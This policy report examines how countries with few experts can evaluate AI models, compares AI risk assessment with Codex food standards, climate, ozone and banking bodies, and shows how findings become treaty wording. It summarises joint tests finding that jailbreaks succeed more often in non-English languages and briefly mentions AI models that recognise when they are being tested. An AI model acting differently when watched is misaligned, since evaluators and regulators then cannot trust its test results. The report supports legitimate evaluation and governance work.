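These figures come from the Panel, which adds that private firms made 91% of the notable models. They mostly show who can build AI, but a country can judge a model without being able to build one. Britain is in the last column, yet some observers think its testing institute has more capacity than the American one.

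The usual figure for political exclusion is the 118 countries that take no part in major discussions of AI governance. The Panel takes this figure from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, but a UN advisory body made the original count in 2024. It chose seven prominent initiatives from outside the UN and found that seven countries were party to all of them, while 118, mostly in the global South, were party to none. UNCTAD's *Global collaboration for inclusive and equitable AI* (2025) lists the initiatives, which include the OECD and G20 principles, the Hiroshima Process, the Bletchley and Seoul declarations and a Council of Europe treaty.

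The figure therefore counts signatures, and it is out of date. Of the UN's 193 members, 118 had joined nothing, which leaves 75 that had. Ninety countries endorsed the New Delhi Declaration in February 2026, so at least 15 of the 118 have now signed an international text on AI. Their signatures show that they sent diplomats to the summit, which is much easier than setting up a laboratory.

The closest thing to a list of states with a public testing institute is the Network's membership of nine countries and the EU, but it is incomplete. Alliancy's *La France et l'Allemagne coordonnent l'évaluation des modèles d'IA* (2026) mentions a German AI Safety and Security Institute, and Beijing has its own institute. Kenya is the Network's only African member. According to Whitehead's *Namibia Opens National AI Institute Built Around Four Gaps* (2026), Namibia opened a national AI institute on 23 September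 2026, but it is mainly for research.

Countries that have set up institutions may still have little ability to test AI systems. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, scored 24 countries on 22 indicators. Most did fairly well on institutions and organisation but worse on technical evaluation and verification. Fewer than 30% of the countries had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. The scores rely on public information, so a government with a competent but secretive testing team would score lower than it should.

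### How the gap distorts an assessment

Evaluators tend to test for the harms they know. The UN Panel gives the example of an AI-powered scam in East Africa that uses local languages and mobile money, the phone-based accounts many people there use to hold and send cash. A model could score well on a fraud test built around fake bank emails, even if the test doesn't cover the scam a Ugandan customer is most likely to encounter. Panels cannot easily correct for this, because the research they read has the same bias. The UN Panel finds that evidence on the effects of AI comes mainly from high-income, English-speaking settings, and that economic studies tend to focus on large firms and formal jobs.

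Some harms would not show up in any test of a model. UNCTAD points to environmental damage from mining for AI hardware, poor conditions in the factories that make it, and the effects of data work on vulnerable areas. A country that lives with these problems has a reason to raise them, but it needs to take part when experts decide what the assessment will cover. Finlay (2026), in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, mentions a forthcoming Global South State of AI Safety Report, which might at least get these harms considered.

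Language is the best-documented distortion. People speak more than 7,000 languages, and the UN Panel cites an estimate that over 1,000 of them have the social, digital and data foundations to be included in AI systems. Developers and evaluators cover a small fraction of those. The Network's exercises on languages and agents found that safeguards vary between languages. Together, the exercises covered eleven languages, and Kiswahili was the only African one.

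The Panel's most alarming example involves Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. Machine translation has turned "smallpox" into "syphilis", and has led to a patient being told that they had received intravenous insecticides instead of antibiotics. Ordinary safety tests would miss both errors because neither came from a harmful request. Finding them takes a Tigrinya speaker with some medical knowledge who has a reason to check the translations.

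A country without testers also has to accept other people's figures. For the gravest risks, so does even France, which has a national institute and several strong laboratories. LeMagIT's *Évaluation des risques de l’IA* (2026) reports that outsiders must generally rely on the developers' own conclusions about offensive hacking and about nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical threats. A government with no such institute or laboratories has the same developers' reports, plus whatever a foreign institute chooses to publish, and is less able to judge how careful they are.

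### What the remedies cost and who has tried them

The least demanding way for these countries to take part is to supply language skills that richer institutes lack. Kenya's institute has done this in the Network by grading Kiswahili answers and writing fraud tasks. Grading mainly requires native speakers with time. If each answer takes three minutes, one person needs about 35 hours to grade answers to the 699 prompts in the languages exercise, and a second annotator brings the total to about 70 hours.

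But grading alone gives a country little influence. UNCTAD notes that many countries in the global South already do essential work for AI, such as content moderation, and have little say in its governance. A country that only grades answers to questions written in London or Singapore is in a similar position. Kenya's ten fraud tasks were only about 6% of the 156 in the agent exercise, but they were probably the most valuable part of its contribution, because institutes elsewhere would have been less likely to think of them.

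Countries with few experts can use free software instead of building their own testing tools. Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot are both open to anyone, and *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) lists evaluation software among the things that institutes can share at very low risk. Running the software still takes skilled staff. Inspect Evals, a library of ready-made tests for Inspect, has contributor guidance called *Best Practices for Evaluations*, which is written for people who know Python and can keep the model's instructions, tools and scoring consistent with one another. A ministry with no programmer should hire one first. France plans to give evaluation tools to at least 16 of its regulators, according to LeMagIT, so even a rich state does not expect every agency to build its own.

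Secondments, in which an institute hosts another government's staff for some months, are one way to train that programmer. The UN Panel suggests them for regulators in a single line and gives no example. They require a host willing to show a foreign official its methods and a home ministry that can spare the person. A team of three loses a third of its capacity while one member is away, and may lose it for good if the trainee finds a better job abroad. Industry jobs are a strong draw, and UNCTAD reports that the share of new AI PhDs from North American universities who went to work in industry rose from 21% in 2004 to 70% in 2020. Sending two people from neighbouring countries to the same host, and promising them posts on their return, would reduce the risk a little.

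Adan and colleagues warn that it could be wasteful for every country to create its own institute, and suggest regional ones. A regional institute needs a host, a budget and members who agree on which languages and risks come first. The EU already plays this role for Germany and Italy, which have taken part in the Network only through it. But national governments in the EU also want their own capacity. France and Germany agreed in Bonn on 17 July 2026 to work more closely on evaluating advanced models, although Alliancy notes that their declaration specified no projects or funding.

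Africa's most concrete attempt is in Eswatini, where the national standards authority and an organisation called AICE Africa launched an AI safety and standards centre on 27 October 2026. The centre is to include a laboratory that tests systems against African languages, data and infrastructure, according to allAfrica's *Eswatini, Aice Africa to Establish Ai Safety Centre*. The Standard's *Africa seeks control of AI safety as Eswatini launches standards centre* adds that the laboratory would develop shared assessment methods and a baseline report for the continent. The laboratory is still a proposal, and the partners accept that certification must wait for validated methods, qualified staff and accreditation.

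Starting from a standards authority is sensible because such bodies already know how to test products and keep records. France similarly created its AI institute, INESIA, out of four existing public bodies. One of them, the national metrology laboratory (LNE), reports that it had specialised in measuring AI for more than 15 years and had carried out over 1,500 evaluations (LNE, 2025). Few countries have a laboratory with this experience, but most have an office that certifies scales or medicines.

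Other regions have started with political agreements or proposals. The SciDev.Net news report *Latin America unites on ethical AI roadmap* describes a plan, agreed by 20 countries, that includes a new expert group on disinformation. In September 2026 President Cyril Ramaphosa recommended that the BRICS countries set up a mechanism for independent scientific evaluation of AI, according to ITWeb's *Ramaphosa warns against ‘reckless’ AI approach*. Because BRICS includes China, such a mechanism could start with substantial expertise, though most of it would come from China.

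Shared computing matters less for testing models than for building them, though it is the remedy politicians mention most. UNCTAD proposes a global facility modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes smaller groups that pool machines and expertise. It cites an EU plan, a Brazilian programme that supports 100 research projects with Latin American and African partners, and an African initiative that charges for its services in local currencies. All of these need reliable electricity and an agreed way to divide computing time. A testing team would want a guaranteed share, because it would otherwise queue behind people training models.

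Testing chat answers takes little computing, but testing agents costs much more. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that 21,730 agent runs for one leaderboard cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each. At that price, one pass through the Network's 156 agent tasks would cost under $300. But a single run of GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants, can cost $2,829 on a frontier model. A ministry comparing five such models, with three runs each to see how much the scores vary, would spend about $42,000. The same article cites tests in which the cost of identical tasks varied 33-fold with the agent set-up, so a team with little money should try a simple set-up first.

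The Secretary-General's proposed Global Fund on AI, which the UN Panel mentions as one way to pool computing, data, energy and talent, could pay for any of this. It would need donors and a rule reserving some of the money for evaluation, since one data centre could cost as much as dozens of testing teams. In 2024, Adan and colleagues made the more modest suggestion of joint funding within the Network for members that lack resources. Ten governments that already work together could probably agree on that sooner than the whole UN could agree on a fund, but the money would reach only Network members.

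### Three analysts and an open-weight model

Suppose an East African finance ministry has three analysts, one of whom can program, and a mobile-money company wants to use an open-weight model for its customer helpline in Kiswahili and a smaller local language.

The analysts start from the decision that their work will inform, as the French institute advises. According to AISI's summary, they should also settle who the work is for and which results would change the next step. The ministry can let the helpline open in both languages, in one, or in neither until the company adds safeguards. Starting from this decision saves a lot of work. The analysts do not need to find out whether the model could help somebody make a pathogen, because anyone can download it whatever the ministry decides.

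They then follow the second part of the French advice and begin with a light test. They write 100 prompts, each in both languages. Half are ordinary questions on which a bad answer would cost a customer money, such as how to recover a payment sent to the wrong number. In the other half, the user asks for help with fraud, such as a message that would persuade a stranger to reveal a PIN. The ordinary questions also show whether the model understands the smaller language, so that the analysts do not mistake a failure to understand for safe behaviour. The analysts send every prompt through the company's own app. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) argues for this because people experience an AI system's risks through the application, not the bare model.

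The model gives 6 bad answers in Kiswahili and 21 in the smaller language. The 15-point gap has a standard error of about 4.7, so chance is unlikely to explain it, and the ministry can hold back the smaller language without a larger study. If the scores had been 6 and 10, the gap would have been about the size of its standard error. The analysts would then have needed roughly 370 prompts in each language to distinguish a real difference of that size from chance, and they would have had to decide whether four points mattered enough to justify the work.

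This work takes only about 53 hours, or a little over two days per analyst, assuming 20 minutes to write each prompt in two languages and three minutes for each of two people to grade each of the 200 answers. If fewer than two analysts speak the smaller language, the ministry should pay speakers to grade, because a judge model is likely to be least reliable in that language, where the analysts are also least able to catch its mistakes.

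The team can also spot-check other people's work. If a foreign institute has published the model's answers in Kiswahili along with its grades, the analysts can regrade 60 at random in about three hours. If 5% of the grades are wrong, they have a 95% chance of finding at least one error. They may well find mistranslations that the institute could not. Since the weights are public, they can also rerun some prompts and confirm from the file's fingerprint that the company is using the model the institute tested.

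Analysts in countries with few experts have to take some claims on trust, including any about a closed model they cannot query, any based on a test with secret questions, and most findings on biology or serious hacking. They can still ask who ran the test, who paid for it, which version was tested, with what access and in which languages. If the only answer is that the developer tested its own model in English, the analysts should tell their minister that nobody independent has checked the claim, as French officials often have to do.

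The French institute also tells evaluators to state the limits of their work. Here the ministry would have to say that it tested one version of one app with 100 prompts, and that it did not test what a fraudster could do with the model after downloading and retraining it.

### Whether help creates dependence

Some kinds of help would leave a country more exposed than before. The UN Panel warns that countries which rely on foreign models, cloud services and data may gain access to AI but lose practical control over its standards, safeguards and fit with local needs. It also mentions the "coercive power" of withdrawing computing support. Yet its remedies include preferential access to companies' models and free computing credits for local developers, which a supplier could cancel at any time. Britain lost early access to an American model in 2026 despite its alliance with the US and its well-staffed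 institute, and a small state would have less to bargain with.

At the UN General Assembly in September 2026, Pakistan supported calls to pace frontier AI but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping" (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026, *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*). The concern is reasonable, because if a few states can test dangerous models and everyone else has to accept their verdicts, safety findings become a convenient reason to withhold technology, even if nobody intends that.

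Staying out also has drawbacks, and they are probably larger. UNCTAD argues that technology companies have much less reason to cooperate with governments in small markets than in large ones. If a small state refuses help, its citizens will still use foreign chatbots and its banks will still buy foreign models, so it will lose its influence over the standards while remaining largely dependent on foreign AI. The Panel also says that countries without computing or testing capacity risk losing the chance to shape emerging global standards and to keep their talented people.

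A recipient should therefore consider what it would keep if the donor left. It would keep a trained analyst, a copy of Inspect, a downloaded model and a set of test questions in the national language, but not credits on a foreign company's servers. However, the best open-weight models are often Chinese, and Chatham House describes the choice between these and proprietary American systems as difficult. The UN Panel also notes that the developer of a downloaded model cannot intervene if someone removes its safeguards.

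The test questions may be the best investment of the four. Bruno Sportisse, who heads the French computing institute Inria, argues in Alliancy's *L’Inria doit faire de la recherche de très haut niveau dans l’urgence* that developers become interested in talking to a public body once it has its own private benchmarks. He concedes that evaluation will not get far if developers refuse to share information such as model weights. His argument is stronger for France than for Eswatini, because a developer may not care how it scores in a market of a million people. A private test in a language that 100 million people speak across several countries would be harder to ignore, so neighbours have good reason to build one together.

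### An equal vote and an equal ability to judge

Every state has one vote in the UN General Assembly, but a vote does not help a delegation judge whether the evidence before it is sound. Eight of the UN Panel's 40 members come from African countries, so Africa has a fair share of the people reviewing the research. It has a much smaller part in producing that research, because only one of the Network's ten members is African.

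Adan and colleagues propose that countries with an established institute be core members of the Network, with votes. Countries just beginning work on AI safety would be associates, who could take part in working groups and use some shared resources but not vote. Adan and colleagues see a trade-off in admitting newcomers, who may have less expertise or weaker cybersecurity, because wider membership also brings legitimacy and may expose safety problems that existing members overlook.

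Adan and colleagues' rule is defensible for purely technical guidance, because a member that has never run an evaluation has little to add to a vote on how many tokens a model may use. The rule works badly for choosing what to test, because a government doesn't need a laboratory to know that its citizens are losing their savings to phone scams. It would also be wrong for decisions about how much risk to accept, because each country has as good a claim as any other to make them. Adan and colleagues themselves call these decisions more normative than empirical and would leave them outside the Network.

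A delegation that has a vote but cannot judge the evidence will usually rely on someone else's opinion, which may come from an ally, a donor or a company. Relying on several sources is safer. A regional institute could brief all its members, and a Panel member from a neighbouring country could explain a finding.

Shared methods would also make it easier for small teams to use each other's work. At the Global Dialogue in Geneva, Costa Rica proposed a minimum level of compatibility between national approaches by 2027, which Chatham House thinks could include common terms, comparable risk categories and multilingual evaluation methods. Chatham House expects the UN route to do more to help countries outside the US-China rivalry than to restrain the US or China. If the finance ministry's prompts followed a common format, a ministry in another country could translate all 100 in a few days and compare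 the two countries' helplines.

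## How expert assessment feeds voluntary norms in other fields

For more than 60 years, governments have been agreeing on the safety of foods they cannot test themselves. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the World Health Organization (WHO) jointly run the Codex Alimentarius Commission, which adopts food standards that no country has to follow. Separate committees of scientists advise it. Climate change, the ozone layer and banking have comparable arrangements, and designers of AI institutions often borrow from them. Codex is the most useful case because its records cover every step from a manufacturer's laboratory data to a number in an agreed standard, as well as occasions when governments accepted the science but still disagreed about the number.

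### From a company's data to a residue limit

Ractopamine is a feed additive that makes pigs and cattle put on muscle instead of fat. Traces remain in the meat, and an importing country needs to know how much is safe to eat. The Joint FAO/WHO Expert Committee on Food Additives assesses this for Codex.

The work begins when a government asks Codex to put a drug on a priority list. The committee's secretariat calls for data 10 to 12 months before a meeting. The drug's manufacturer usually prepares the file, and FAO (2016) expects it to include full reports and raw data for every study cited. Food Safety Magazine reports a deadline of 31 July 2026 for a meeting in January 2027.

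The experts who write the first draft receive the file about six months before the meeting. They don't represent their employers or governments, and they take no part in evaluating a substance in which they have declared an interest. They may not show the file to colleagues at home, and afterwards they return or destroy it, whichever the manufacturer prefers. The manufacturer may check a draft for technical errors but does not see the evaluation itself. AI evaluators have much less information, because developers mostly decide which internal reports to share.

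The committee then works out a safe intake. Animal studies of ractopamine gave widely varying results, so the committee relied on a study of six healthy volunteers, according to an opinion by the EU's food safety agency reproduced on the farming website Engormix. The dose that had no effect on them was 67 micrograms per kilogram of body weight. The committee divided this by a safety factor of 50 and rounded the result from 1.34 to 1 microgram per kilogram. This is the acceptable daily intake, the amount a person can eat every day for life without appreciable risk. For someone who weighs 60 kg, it is 60 micrograms a day.

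To turn the safe intake into limits for meat, the experts study how quickly the drug leaves each edible tissue, as FAO's *JECFA Toolbox for Veterinary Drug Residues Risk Assessment* (2024) outlines. They recommended limits of 10 micrograms per kilogram for muscle and fat, 40 for liver and 90 for kidney (IPCS INCHEM, *Ractopamine*, 2006). By convention, the committee assumes that a person eats 300 g of muscle, 100 g of liver, 50 g of kidney and 50 g of fat a day. That much meat at the limits would contain 3 + 4 + 4.5 + 0.5 = 12 micrograms of ractopamine, a fifth of the safe intake. The committee's own total is higher because it also counts the drug's breakdown products.

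Whether a limit on residues in food is safe depends on what people eat. In 2010 China submitted its own data on pig tissues, and the committee checked the limits again. FAO (2010) reports that they were still safe for muscle, liver, kidney and fat, but not for lung, which is an ordinary food in China. AI evaluators who overlook local scams similarly miss risks that matter in a particular place.

### Who assesses and who decides

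In its 2003 working principles, the Codex Alimentarius Commission calls the scientists "risk assessors" and the governments "risk managers". It asks for a "functional separation" between them to protect the integrity of the science and reduce conflicts of interest. Its *Procedural Manual* still had the same wording in 2023.

Governments and experts are supposed to talk to each other. Governments settle a "risk assessment policy" in advance, covering matters such as which patterns of exposure to consider, and give the experts a clear mandate. The experts report their assumptions and uncertainties, and the governments decide what the uncertainty means for policy. Under FAO's guidance, the experts never vote on a scientific question. Members who disagree can put their opinion and reasons in the report.

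The roles overlap more than the rule suggests. A safety factor of 100 would have given a safe intake of 0.67 micrograms instead of 1, and no experiment can show which factor is right, so experts who choose one are also choosing how cautious to be. Codex therefore asks governments to set the policy beforehand. The UN General Assembly told its Panel on AI to leave out military uses, but did not tell it how cautious to be when evidence is limited.

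Most public AI institutes have a different problem because they are part of a government, which may test a model, negotiate the text that uses the result and also want its own companies to sell abroad. The UN Panel, whose members serve as individuals, is closer to the Codex approach than the Network is.

Another of the principles suits AI well. If there is evidence of a risk to health but the data are incomplete, the Commission should not set a standard but should consider a related text, such as a code of practice, that the available evidence can support. Most serious AI risks fit that description. For now, the rule would steer drafters towards advice on conduct, such as how to test a model before release, and away from numerical thresholds.

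### Two votes on growth promoters

The expert committee could not set a safe intake for ractopamine at its first assessment in 1992, and set one only in 2004. From 2010 the proposed residue limits were held at Step 8, the last stage of the Codex procedure, because governments could not agree to adopt them. A mediation group tried to resolve the disagreement, but the EU complained of irregularities in how it worked, according to a meeting record reproduced by the University of Reading (2011).

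At the Commission's session in Rome in July 2012, Ghana asked for a vote and the EU asked for a secret ballot. Delegates voted 92 to 41 for secrecy, 68 to 64 to proceed, and 69 to 67 to adopt the limits, according to the US Department of Agriculture's *Delegate's Report, 35th Session of the Codex Alimentarius Commission* (2012). UN News (2012) and WHO's *UN food safety body sets limits on veterinary growth promoting drug* give the same final count and also report seven abstentions.

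The EU protested that standards must be "universally accepted" to be universally applicable. Its statement, in 3tres3's *Statement by the EU on ractopamine* (2012), gave the margin as a single vote, while its ministers later counted two, according to 3tres3 (2012). Either description is fair, because the vote would have been tied if one delegation had changed sides. The ballot was secret, but the Council of the European Union's *Ractopamine* (2012) names China, India and Russia among the opponents. The EU has banned growth promoters, and meat from animals treated with them, since 1996.

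The American report gives one side's account, describing the scientific issues as resolved, apart from the limit for lung, and the opposition as mainly about consumer concerns. The EU's food safety agency, EFSA, had found weaknesses in the data behind the committee's assessment that would undermine any proposed limit. The study of six volunteers was originally a preliminary one. The ractopamine vote therefore involved disputes over science as well as policy.

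Zilpaterol, a similar drug for cattle, is a clearer example. In 2012 the EU and others opposed assessing it, arguing that this would waste time because the EU would block consensus anyway. The US replied that nobody should prejudge the decision before the scientific assessment was done. The Codex Commission put the drug on the list for assessment after FAO's legal counsel advised that drugs meeting the criteria had always been listed.

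Eleven years later, the chair consulted about 90 members and found no further scientific objections. According to USDA's *Report of the United States Delegate to the 46th Session* (2023), the Commission reconfirmed that the assessment was a "robust basis" for limits, then voted 88 to 49 to adopt them, with 11 abstentions. The EU had correctly predicted that there would be no consensus, but the assessment was still worth doing because governments that had accepted it could no longer easily present a dispute about farming policy as a dispute about toxicity. Joint AI risk assessments could similarly help diplomats separate policy disputes from technical ones.

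Votes like these are unusual. At the same 2023 session, the Commission adopted 426 pesticide limits and took all its other decisions by consensus, though some members recorded reservations. Expert advice usually becomes a Codex standard without much trouble, but it does not settle the matter when governments object to the practice itself.

### How voluntary standards gained legal weight

In the zilpaterol debate, Britain proposed a footnote that might have let members openly decline to accept the limits. The US and many others refused, arguing that the footnote would devalue the standard and that Codex standards were voluntary anyway. The dispute suggests that these standards carry weight even though they are voluntary, since otherwise the footnote would hardly have mattered.

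Codex standards have had legal consequences since the World Trade Organization (WTO) was founded in 1995. WTO agreements refer to Codex, and the Council of the European Union noted in 2012 that this had given Codex texts "increased legal relevance". A country is presumed to comply with WTO rules if its food laws conform to a Codex standard. It may set stricter rules, but must justify them with a risk assessment if another member challenges them.

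In July 1995 Codex adopted limits for growth hormones in beef by 33 votes to 29. The US and Canada challenged the EU's ban on hormone-treated beef, and in 1998 the WTO's appeal judges ruled that the EU had not based it on an adequate risk assessment. The EU kept the ban, and in 1999 the US put retaliatory tariffs on European goods worth about $117 million a year.

This kind of legal weight depends on a working tribunal. The WTO's appeals body lost its quorum in December 2019 because the US had blocked new appointments. After that, a losing government could stall a ruling by appealing it.

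A non-binding AI text could gain force in the same way. If a trade agreement referred to the Network's *Best Practice*, ten members would have written a rule for countries that had no part in drafting it. Governments that foresee this will probably bargain harder over the wording, so non-binding texts will take longer to agree.

### The climate panel's line-by-line approval

Codex governments vote on a number that scientists have proposed. In the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), scientists write a long report from published research and draft a summary for policymakers. Representatives of 195 member states then approve the summary line by line, with the scientists who wrote it in the room to object if new wording departs from the report. The whole process typically takes five to seven years, according to *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget,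 Dennis and colleagues, 2024), the Carnegie Endowment's proposal for AI.

The advantage is that governments cannot easily dismiss a sentence they have approved. Pouget and colleagues credit this with carrying findings directly into national and international policy. They also value the relationships that officials form during the process.

Compromise can weaken the summaries, however. Critics have accused the panel of making overly optimistic predictions to reach agreement. In Berlin in 2014, governments removed figures on countries' emissions by income group from one summary. The figures stayed in the full report, which far fewer officials read.

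The delay would be worse for AI. If the length of software tasks that models can complete kept doubling every seven months, the slowest recent estimate, it would grow nearly 400-fold during a five-year cycle. This is why Pouget and colleagues wanted line-by-line approval only on the slower UN track of their proposal. The UN instead lets its Panel publish without government approval, which is faster but means that no government has to endorse the findings.

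Pouget and colleagues also describe a milder version, used by the UN-backed platform on biodiversity. Its member states help set the scope of each assessment and approve the summary, usually in less detail. For AI, governments could agree on the questions beforehand, as in Codex, and leave the answers to the scientists.

### Ozone chemicals and bank capital

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which controls chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is a binding treaty, but it is relevant here because its members must review the controls at least every four years using reports from expert panels. Three panels now cover atmospheric science, the effects of ozone loss, and the technology and economics of substitutes. The last includes industry specialists, since companies know which substitutes work.

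Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, before scientists had settled what caused the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The treaty at first required only a halving of CFCs, the main ozone-depleting chemicals. As the evidence strengthened, governments agreed in 1990 to phase CFCs out and in 1992 to do so sooner. Pouget and colleagues call shared scientific understanding a necessary precondition for progress in fields such as climate change, but for ozone a partial understanding was enough to start, because the treaty set a date for its next review.

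The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and regulators, writes standards for how much capital banks should hold. The standards have no legal force until members put them into their own rules. To choose the numbers, the committee runs quantitative impact studies. Banks apply a draft rule to their own books and send the results to their national regulator in confidence. The regulator checks the results, and the committee publishes averages and ranges that don't identify individual banks.

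A study of 263 banks, published in December 2010, found that large international banks had an average core capital ratio of 11.1% before the deductions and adjustments required by the new Basel III rules, and 5.7% after them. Regulators could see that the new definition of capital roughly halved the ratio, and could estimate how much capital banks would need to raise to meet a given minimum. Nobody has yet asked AI developers to test their current models against a draft standard in confidence, to show drafters how many would fail.

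### How far the comparison with AI holds

| | What experts study | Measure of harm | Who holds the data | Pace of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food residues | A fixed molecule | Intake against a safe dose | Manufacturers, who submit it to get a limit | Decades |
| Climate | One physical system | Warming, with disputed estimates of damage | Mostly public bodies and universities | Years to decades |
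| Ozone | A list of chemicals | Ozone loss per tonne | Public monitors, and industry for substitutes | Years |
| Bank capital | Balance sheets that banks rearrange | Losses against capital | Banks, which regulators can compel to report | Months to years |
| Advanced AI | Models and agents that developers keep replacing | None that covers the main risks | Developers, who mostly share by choice | Months |

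Banking is the closest match to AI in what is being assessed, because banks react to the rules. They move risks to wherever the capital charge is lower, so regulators have to keep revising their standards. AI models that recognise a test create a similar difficulty. Developers also change the tools and filters around a model, so a finding may not apply to next month's version. Ractopamine, by contrast, was the same molecule in 2012 as in 1992, so twenty years of research on it accumulated.

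AI also lacks an agreed measure of harm. A toxicologist can express the risk from a residue as a share of the safe intake, and a chemist can compare any ozone-depleting gas with a reference CFC. Evaluators can count how often a model gives a harmful answer but cannot yet convert that count into expected injuries or losses, so a numerical limit like the one for ractopamine would give a false impression of precision.

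Private firms hold the crucial data in food, banking and AI, but their reasons for sharing it differ. A drug company shares data to get a Codex limit, which makes meat containing its product easier to export. A bank that withholds figures from its regulator may lose its licence. An AI developer can usually release a model without showing it to a foreign institute. Among the Network's members, the EU comes closest to having a bank regulator's powers, because its AI Act lets the AI Office demand documents from developers of general-purpose models.

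Codex procedures are far too slow for AI, because a norm would describe models no longer in use by the time it was adopted. They struggle with new technology even within food. In July 2026, the EU asked the Codex Alimentarius Commission to begin work on principles for assessing foods from new production systems. The Commission did not approve the work and set up a group to review existing rules and report to its next session, according to Tomorrow's Food and Feed's *Main Outcome of the 49th meeting of the Codex Alimentarius Commission*.

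Some people expect much more from these precedents. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the World Internet Conference by Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues (2025), calls the climate panel a "blueprint" for assessing AI risks under high uncertainty. It also praises the WTO for settling disputes efficiently, although the WTO's appeals body had stopped hearing appeals six years earlier.

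Pouget and colleagues are more doubtful. They argue that AI's effects are harder to measure and predict than those of climate change, and more entangled in national rivalry. The most current evidence is proprietary, and much of the best research appears without peer review. They add that later attempts to copy the climate panel have not gained the same traction, and that the panel has struggled with growing politicisation. People who argue from precedent tend to pick the bodies that succeeded. Still, the two camps are not far apart. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh is also among the many contributors to the Carnegie paper, which recommends something like the climate panel for the UN's work.

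The doubts apply mainly to copying whole institutions, and smaller procedures are easier to transfer. AI institutes could accept raw data under a promise to return or destroy it, and governments could tell assessors in advance how cautious to be. A treaty-style review date would let drafters act on provisional evidence, though AI would need a review every few months rather than every four years. An impact study on the Basel model would be harder to arrange because most institutes cannot compel a developer to take part. But developers already accept pre-release tests voluntarily, and a study that published only ranges would embarrass them less than a test that named their models.

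## How a finding becomes a sentence in an agreed text

In food safety, governments vote on a number that scientists have already worked out. Drafters of AI texts start with less precise material, such as a test report full of caveats or a chapter by a panel, and have to find wording that follows from it and that other governments will accept. Opponents will attack the text if it goes beyond the evidence, but a text that is too cautious won't require anyone to do anything.

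### Seven steps, followed with one finding

The finding that safeguards vary by language is a good one to practise on, because the Network's languages exercise produced it using public methods and one agreed text already includes it.

The drafter first writes a sentence that includes both the finding and what was tested: "In joint tests published in 2025, jailbreaks against two chat models generally worked better in other languages than in English." The shorter "AI is less safe in other languages" overstates the finding, because the models did better in French than in English on some privacy prompts.

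Next the drafter works out how confident to be in each part of that sentence. The Japanese team found a 37-point gap between one model's jailbreak rates in Japanese and English, with a standard error of about 4 points if the team used all 251 jailbreak prompts. Chance cannot explain a gap that large, so the testers can be very sure that this model's safeguards differed between the two languages. They can be fairly sure that jailbreaks tend to work better outside English, since more than one team saw the pattern. They know little about the size of the gap in a model on sale today, because the published figures come from single runs.

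The finding covers only ten languages and two models that newer ones have long overtaken, and it concerns chat rather than agents. A norm confined to those two models would be useless, so drafters have to extend the finding. But they should know that the extension relies on the argument that developers have less data in most other languages, not on the tests themselves.

The finding helps policymakers decide whether a company that sells a chatbot in Korean should test it in Korean. It isn't enough to decide whether a government should keep the chatbot off the market until its Korean safeguards match its English ones. That also depends on how much harm the gap causes and what Korean speakers would lose by waiting, and the exercise measured neither.

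The drafter writes a candidate clause only at this stage, and it must name who acts, what they do and when. A clause without an actor, such as "safeguards should be tested in relevant languages", lets every reader assume someone else will do the work.

In negotiation, governments mostly change verbs and qualifiers. "Note" commits them to the least, followed by "encourage", "should" and "will". A qualifier can undo the commitment made by a strong verb. In the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), the text that led to the Network, governments planned to share information about models "as appropriate" and to exchange evaluations "where appropriate", and left each participant to decide what was appropriate. The climate panel includes its scientists in this stage. Drafters of an AI text could at least ask the testers whether the final wording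 still follows from their results.

The last step is to set a review date. Because AI changes unevenly, drafters should also list events that would bring the review forward, such as a new joint exercise with different results.

### Matching the evidence to the clause

Different clauses need different evidence, and some need surprisingly little.

| Clause | Evidence it needs | What existed by December 2026 |
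|---|---|---|
| Definition | Borderline cases on which experts disagree | Two meanings of "loss of control" in expert reports |
| Test procedure | Trials that show which choices change a score | Three joint exercises, and guidance on capability tests |
| Reporting request | A record of what outsiders cannot find out | Audits of published scores and company frameworks |
| Incident notice | Cases in which an earlier warning would have helped | The 2026 break-ins, known largely from companies' disclosures |
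| Threshold | A measure that different teams can reproduce, tied to an amount of harm | Nothing adequate for the main risks |
| Review clause | The speed at which findings go out of date | Estimates of how fast models improve |

Asking for incident notices requires the least scientific evidence. One serious case that other countries could have learned from is enough reason to ask for reports, and a mistaken request means some extra paperwork for companies.

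Definitions are hard to agree on because the same term can mean different things in different rules. In a session of the Global Dialogue, automatically transcribed in the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*, Syed Ahmed of the technology company Infosys compared two meanings of "transparency". He said that under the standards of ISO, the international standards body, it means that a model can explain its output, while under the EU's AI Act it means keeping logs and other evidence. His company had tried using an AI model to match the rules, which was much harder than expected because the matching has to go down to individual controls. In the same session Yoichi Iida, an adviser to the Japanese government, was more optimistic. His colleagues had compared the Hiroshima framework with one from ASEAN, the group of South-East Asian states, and found far more in common than not. Both may be right,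 since two texts can easily agree at the level of principles. Drafters will discover disagreements sooner if they define a term by the records somebody would have to show.

### Four clauses on language, from weak to strong

These four invented clauses all draw on the languages exercise.

- Noting clause: "We note evidence that the safeguards of AI systems can perform differently across languages."
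- Disclosure clause: "We encourage developers to publish the languages in which they have tested each system's safeguards."
- Testing clause: "Organisations should test a system's safeguards in every language in which they offer it, and have native speakers check the grading."
- Pass mark: "Organisations should not offer a system in any language in which fewer than 85% of its answers to a safeguard test are acceptable."

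One solid example is enough to support the noting clause, and the Japanese result provides it. The clause is limited to the claim that safeguards can differ, so new models are unlikely to make it false, and it doesn't call for any action. It becomes useful later, because a government that has accepted it will find it awkward to argue that testing only in English is enough.

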